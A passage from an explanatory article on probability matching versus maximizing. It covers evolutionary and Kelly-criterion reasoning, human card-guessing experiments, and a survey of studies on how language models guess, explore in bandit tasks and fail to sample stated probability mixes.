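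Let f be that probability and p the share of generations in which a succeeds. A large lineage then multiplies by 3f when a succeeds and by 3(1 − f) when b does. Growth compounds, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers:

p ln(3f) + (1 − p) ln(3(1 − f))

The slope is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at f = p. The best strategy for the lineage is therefore exact probability matching. With p = 0.6, the figures are as follows:

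| Chance of choosing a | Average offspring per individual | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50-fold |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.53-fold |
| 80% | 1.68 | 1.38-fold |
| 90% | 1.74 | 1.12-fold |
| 100% | 1.80 | Extinction |

A lineage that always chooses *a* has the most offspring on average, but it dies out the first time *a* fails. It has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations. If it does last, it has 59,049 members for each founder, and this rare success raises its average size to 357 per founder. A matching lineage typically grows about 70-fold over the same period and survives bad generations.

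The table also shows that growth changes little with f near the peak. A lineage that chooses at random with equal probabilities grows only 2% more slowly per generation than one that matches, but after 50 generations it is about a third as large as the matching lineage.

Exact matching depends on the wrong choice producing no offspring at all. If the right choice produces R offspring and the wrong one produces W, the formula in the paper reduces to

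f = (pR − (1 − p)W)/(R − W)

with f = 1 whenever the answer is above 1. At 60/40 odds and R = 3, the best f is 0.6 when W is 0, 0.7 when W is 1, and 1 when W is 2. So as the wrong choice becomes less disastrous, natural selection moves from matching through over-matching to maximizing. If the wrong choice always produces nothing, on the other hand, the rewards for being right can differ without changing the result. The lineage should still choose a 60% of the time if a success with b produces ten offspring and a success with a produces three.

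The result depends just as much on the risk being shared. If each individual instead faces separate odds, as when a predator finds some nests and misses others, about 60% of individuals in a large lineage that always chooses a succeed in every generation. The lineage then grows 1.8-fold each time. For any f, growth per generation is three times the accuracy of a card guesser with the same f, so it is highest at f = 1. Brennan and Lo calculate that after 50 generations, the lineage that always chooses a would be about 3,325 times as large as a matching lineage exposed to shared risk.

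The same formula appears in gambling as the *Kelly criterion*, which John Kelly published in 1956 as a way to make a bettor's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a bettor must stake all their money on each card, split however they like between blue and red, and gets back three times the amount they put on the right colour. If 60% of the cards are blue, their money grows fastest in the long run if they put 60% of it on blue and 40% on red every time.

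This bettor splits the stake and does not choose bets at random. A bettor who randomized, staking everything on blue 60% of the time and on red otherwise, would go broke after about two cards on average. A lineage can randomize safely because its many members make separate choices, which together split the stake. Maximizing long-run growth is not always the right goal, even for investors. Brennan and Lo cite the economist Paul Samuelson's argument that it suits only people with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same.

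### Whether the lineage's reason applies to a person guessing cards

Lo and colleagues tested the evolutionary model in the lottery experiment described earlier. Participants guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next, with one picture coming up 70% of the time. A correct guess always earned two virtual dollars, each worth five cents. A wrong guess earned nothing for some participants and one virtual dollar for others. If these payoffs were numbers of offspring, the model would predict matching in the first group and maximizing in the second.

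The researchers recruited 82 people, excluded seven who seemed inattentive, and set aside the first 50 guesses as learning. As predicted, participants who got nothing for a wrong guess chose the less common picture more often than those who got a dollar for one (p = 0.022 in a one-sided test). After adjustment for wealth, age and other factors, the odds of choosing the more common picture were about 1.5 times as high in the dollar group. Neither group's choices fitted the exact percentages the model predicts.

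Ordinary incentives would lead us to expect the opposite result. Choosing the right picture instead of the wrong one earned an extra ten cents in the first group and five in the second, so the first group had more reason to maximize. But the result comes from 75 people, is only moderately strong, and could have other causes. For instance, getting nothing might prompt people to switch more than getting a smaller reward does. Participants who believed they had found a pattern also randomized more, and this association was somewhat stronger than the effect of the payoffs. About half the participants made guesses that depended on their earlier ones, which looks more like following a strategy than drawing at random with fixed odds.

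The model also may not make any prediction about this experiment. Brennan and Lo acknowledge that when prizes are small compared with a person's wealth, the choice has no effect on reproduction and the model leaves f undetermined. The participants' risks were independent too, which favors maximizing even when the stakes are large. Lo and colleagues reply that people may apply preferences that evolved under shared risk to situations those preferences do not fit. That could explain why people match, but matching would still be a mistake in the card task.

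A defender of matching might say that a matching individual in the evolutionary model is not making a mistake either, if what counts is the individual's share of the next generation. Brennan and Lo describe always choosing a as best for the individual because it produces the most offspring on average. When a succeeds in a matching population, 60% of individuals have three offspring each, so each successful parent's share is 1/0.6 times the average. When b succeeds, only 40% have offspring, so each successful parent's share is 1/0.4 times the average. The expected share is 0.6/0.6 = 1 for a and 0.4/0.4 = 1 for b. An individual therefore does equally well with either action, just as a forager does at either site in the ideal free distribution.

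This defense works only because b becomes more valuable when fewer others choose it. In the card task, a correct guess of red earns the same reward however many others guess blue, so a person gains nothing by choosing the less popular color.

Repetition further weakens the case for matching. In the model, an individual makes one choice and may lose everything. In a 70/30 task with 200 cards, someone who always guesses blue can expect about 140 correct answers, while a matcher can expect 116. The maximizer's total will usually fall within 13 of 140. If the number of offspring were proportional to the total score, even a lineage whose members all saw the same cards would do best by maximizing, because good and bad luck would largely even out within each lifetime.

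## What language models do in comparable tasks

Researchers have given language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, many of the tasks they give people. For each guess, the model first assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a separate sampling program then picks one.

The *sampling temperature*, T, controls the second step. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the chance of picking that token is

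pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is simply pᵢ. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at T = 0 the program always takes the likeliest one. Suppose a model has read a long record of 70/30 cards and gives "blue" a probability of 70% and "red" a probability of 30%:

| Temperature | Share of blue guesses | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
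| 2 | 60% | 54% |

The same model, with the same estimate of the odds, matches at one setting and maximizes at another, so matching in its output need not reflect a decision strategy.

The first stage of training should produce the 70% estimate. Developers score the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If blue comes next a share p of the time and the model gives it probability f, the average score equals, apart from a constant, the growth rate of the lineages in Brennan and Lo's model, so both are highest at f = p. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match the real frequencies in this way. A 70% forecast is then correct, and the model loses points only when the sampling program turns that forecast into guesses at a temperature above 0.

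However, a temperature of 1 does not guarantee varied answers. If a model writes out its reasoning first and concludes that blue is more likely, the probability of "blue" as the final word may be close to 100%. Some models give nearly fixed answers even without written reasoning. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told six models how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in 100 flips. At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, behaved as if it scaled up the observed share, so seven heads in ten became 70 in 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others gave more varied estimates.

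### Predicting outcomes

An early direct test for probability matching also used GPT-4o mini, with prompts from November 2024. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian gave the model the results of 100 coin flips, or 100 draws from a bag of black and white balls, that had split 70/30. Some prompts gave only the totals and others listed every outcome. Zaroukian asked the model to predict either the next outcome or the next ten.

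For a single outcome, the model nearly always chose the majority. For ten outcomes, it chose the majority 81% of the time with coins and 84% with balls, which is over-matching. If the odds stayed at 70/30, its expected accuracy would be about 62% with coins and 64% with balls, compared with 70% for choosing the majority every time.

These averages could combine different kinds of reply. For example, the average would be 81% heads if 37% of the replies were all heads and the rest had seven heads each. The model also miscounted the listed outcomes, in one case reporting 62 black balls and 48 white ones out of 100. Zaroukian concludes that the results are not clear evidence of either matching or maximizing.

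The request for ten outcomes is also ambiguous for a program trained to continue text, because the aim could be to get as many flips right as possible or to imitate the coin. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the most probable sequence is rarely a typical one. A model that writes a realistic run of flips, with some tails among the heads, has imitated the coin well but predicted it badly.

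This resembles Koehler and James's account of human matching, in which people form an expectation of the whole series and use it as their set of bets. But people also match when they bet on one roll at a time and can see the odds, and models mostly do not. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five models and 120 people bet in each round on whether a coin was hidden in a red or a blue box, in a row of ten. All five models maximized in their choice of colour, picking the more common one almost every time, even when the boxes split 6:4, while the people often did not. The models were less good at deciding how much to stake, and Gemini 1.5 Pro bet so cautiously that it scored below the people.

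In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. Telling them the coin's bias helped little. Models without instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, still gave heads about 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said. Showing example flips worked better. Just three in the prompt brought Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's true odds, though even 100 did not close the gap completely.

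The researchers compared these changes with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. They used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' probabilities followed the rule fairly well once the researchers gave older flips less weight by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new flip. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

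For the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, γ was only 0.47, so all the earlier flips together weigh at most 0.47/(1 − 0.47), or about 0.9 times as much as the latest one. If the same γ applied to a steady 70/30 coin, the likeliest token would always be the same as the last flip. The model would then match at temperature 0 as well as at temperature 1, and be right 58% of the time at both settings. Temperature 0 produces maximizing only if the model's probabilities consistently favour the more common outcome.

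Gupta and colleagues measured only forecasts, so their models made no choices that could match or maximize. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) estimated how models turn a forecast into a choice. In their game, one of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. After two to fifteen test presses, the player had to name the 90% button. The researchers fitted a number κ, which works like 1/T in the temperature formula, to each player's final answers. At κ = 1, a player who is 70% sure of a button names it 70% of the time. At κ = 3, the same player names it about 93% of the time if the remaining 30% rests on one other button.

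For the best models, κ was far above 1, so they nearly always named the button that the evidence favoured. It was closer to 1 for middling models and close to 0 for poor ones, which guessed almost at random. More reasoning generally raised κ. The middling models roughly matched their answers to their confidence in each one, as Thompson sampling does, rather than to how often each button lit up red.

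### Earning rewards

In a bandit task, a model has to learn from its own history of choices and rewards. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to look for gold on two planets, X and Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds at each of several temperature settings.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models almost always started with X and soon settled on one planet or the other. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least four fifths of the time in between 90% and 97% of games. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices much more evenly. Settling on one planet didn't reduce the models' rewards, since any strategy earns about 25 per game, but it shows that they stopped exploring after seeing little evidence.

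When planet X paid off 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds at temperature 0. This is close to maximizing, since a matcher would have chosen X in 75% of rounds. But the models also tended to try X first, and a model that always answered "X" would have had a perfect score, so the result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Raising the temperature usually made little difference, except that Gemini at temperature 2 chose X only 65% of the time, which looks more like noise than a strategy.

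Newer models can also commit early. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar task in which a model repeatedly chose which of two other models to delegate to. Across games, the share of choices going to a given partner clustered near 0% and 100%. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models tested. Such lopsided shares rule out matching, but they are maximizing only if the model settled on the better partner.

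Some older models did match when given full feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times and showed them both payoffs after each choice. In one task, option A paid 6 points on a random half of the trials and option B paid 9 points on the other half. Always choosing B earns an average of 4.5 points per trial, while dividing choices equally earns 3.75.

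The researchers ran each model either as an ordinary conversation or with a full list of past results in every prompt. In three of the four set-ups, the models chose B on 50% to 53% of trials, close to the 50% of trials on which B paid more. Gemini with the full list chose B on 61% of trials, and people chose it on 65%. On average, the models matched and did not look very different from people.

The models' choices came in a quite different order from people's, though. A rule that picks whichever option did better on the previous trial agreed with 87% to 100% of the models' choices, but only 58% of the people's. Changing the temperature from 0.2 to 2 had very little effect, as one would expect if the matching came from copying the last result rather than from random sampling.

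In another task, this habit led to losses. Option A always gave zero points, while B gained one point on 90% of trials and lost ten on the rest, for an average loss of 0.1 points. GPT-4o mini with the full list chose B 90% of the time, which matched how often B did better. After a loss, it went back to B almost as soon as the loss was more than one trial old. People also chose B too often, at 71%, but they were most likely to choose it three trials after a loss, and then gradually became more cautious again.

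*Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates random exploration, which is noise in the choices, from directed exploration, which favours options the player knows less about. In a ten-round game with two options, models that answered immediately showed little directed exploration. It rose to human levels or above when models were prompted to think out loud or were built to reason.

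A second game had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. Even the reasoning models tended to avoid options they were unsure about, and people came closest to the reward from always picking the best option. Reasoning still reduced the models' shortfall substantially, in some cases almost to the human level. None of the models consistently behaved like any one standard algorithm, including Thompson sampling. Both games gave varying numbers of points, so there was no fixed share of wins to match. The models did not consistently maximize either.

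### Producing a stated mix

Some tasks require randomness, as when a player in matching pennies needs to be unpredictable. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When told to answer "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2 of 100 separate requests. Its answers switched almost completely from "0" to "1" as the stated probability passed 50%, and seven other models behaved similarly.

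Raising Gemini's temperature to 2 changed almost nothing. This may be because, by the formula, an answer with a 99.9% probability at temperature 1 still has a 97% probability at temperature 2.

When Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one reply, the average moved towards the stated probability. The models seemed to correct for what they had already written. When the target probability of "1" was 49%, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". When the target was 15% and replies contained ten answers, most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than the 35% expected from independent draws. A similar correction could explain why GPT-4o mini maximized when asked for one outcome and mixed its answers when asked for ten in Zaroukian's test, though the two experiments used different models and instructions.

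In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) repeated the one-answer test on newer models in November 2026. The prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one with a given probability between 1% and 99%. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave 960 answers, after reasoning, to prompts that assigned the letters unequal probabilities. A model that followed those probabilities would have chosen the less likely letter about 166 times. Claude and Gemini never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it six times.

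Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter with probability 25%, a model can call the tool and choose that letter if the number is below 0.25. All three models used the tool every time, and they now chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times. They had interpreted the instruction correctly before, but had no reliable way to carry it out without the tool.

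Showing the models their own past choices was less successful. When the probabilities were unequal, the same three models still chose one option almost every time. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, instead matched the target proportion too regularly for its choices to be random. Told to choose a letter one third of the time, it chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Random draws would produce that count in about 12 of the 48.

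Foster contrasts these nearly pure answers with the human tendency to match, but the two tasks reward different things. People in the card task earn money for correct guesses, and nobody asks them to mix. Foster explicitly told the models to mix, and no letter was correct. Always giving the likelier answer is therefore a failure in Foster's task, though it is the best strategy in the card task. Asking people to produce a 70/30 random sequence would be a closer comparison, because it tests their ability to randomize rather than their judgement about which strategy earns the most.

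In Foster's version of matching pennies, the models also had to work out the right mix for themselves. In equilibrium, one player plays each action half the time, no matter how large a prize one of the actions offers that player. When that prize was eight times the base amount, each of the six models tested chose the action offering it in at least 95% of replies. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people also chose that action.

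In many of the replies Foster read, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly but still argued for a single action. The random-number tool brought Claude and GPT-6 Luna close to equilibrium. Gemini used the tool in only 38% of its decisions when the prize was largest, and an opponent who had studied its choices could still profit from them.

Training may explain part of this preference for pure answers. Yang and Zhang suspect reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers to test questions. They did not test this, but the card task supports the idea. A model rewarded for each correct guess does best by guessing blue every time, whereas under the logarithmic score used in the first stage of training, it does best by giving blue a probability of 70%.

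A different reward can teach a model to mix its answers. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that could usually describe a requested distribution correctly but not sample from it. Told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Its probabilities were wrong before any sampling, so changing the temperature could not fix them. The best method they tried without further training removed only 19% of the error.

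Rewarding a whole batch of answers for having the right mix fails too, because the training method compares answers within a batch and would give them all the same score. Arabi and colleagues instead score each answer separately:

score = 2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other answers in the batch)

If the target is 30% red and only 10% of the other answers are red, a red answer scores +0.4 and a blue one −0.4. Training therefore makes red answers more likely until they reach 30%. After training, the model gave "heads" a probability of 4.1% for the 0.5% coin, which is about eight times the correct value but far closer than before. The training took one to three hours on a graphics processor. It also improved sampling from kinds of distribution the model had not practised on, and largely preserved its other abilities.
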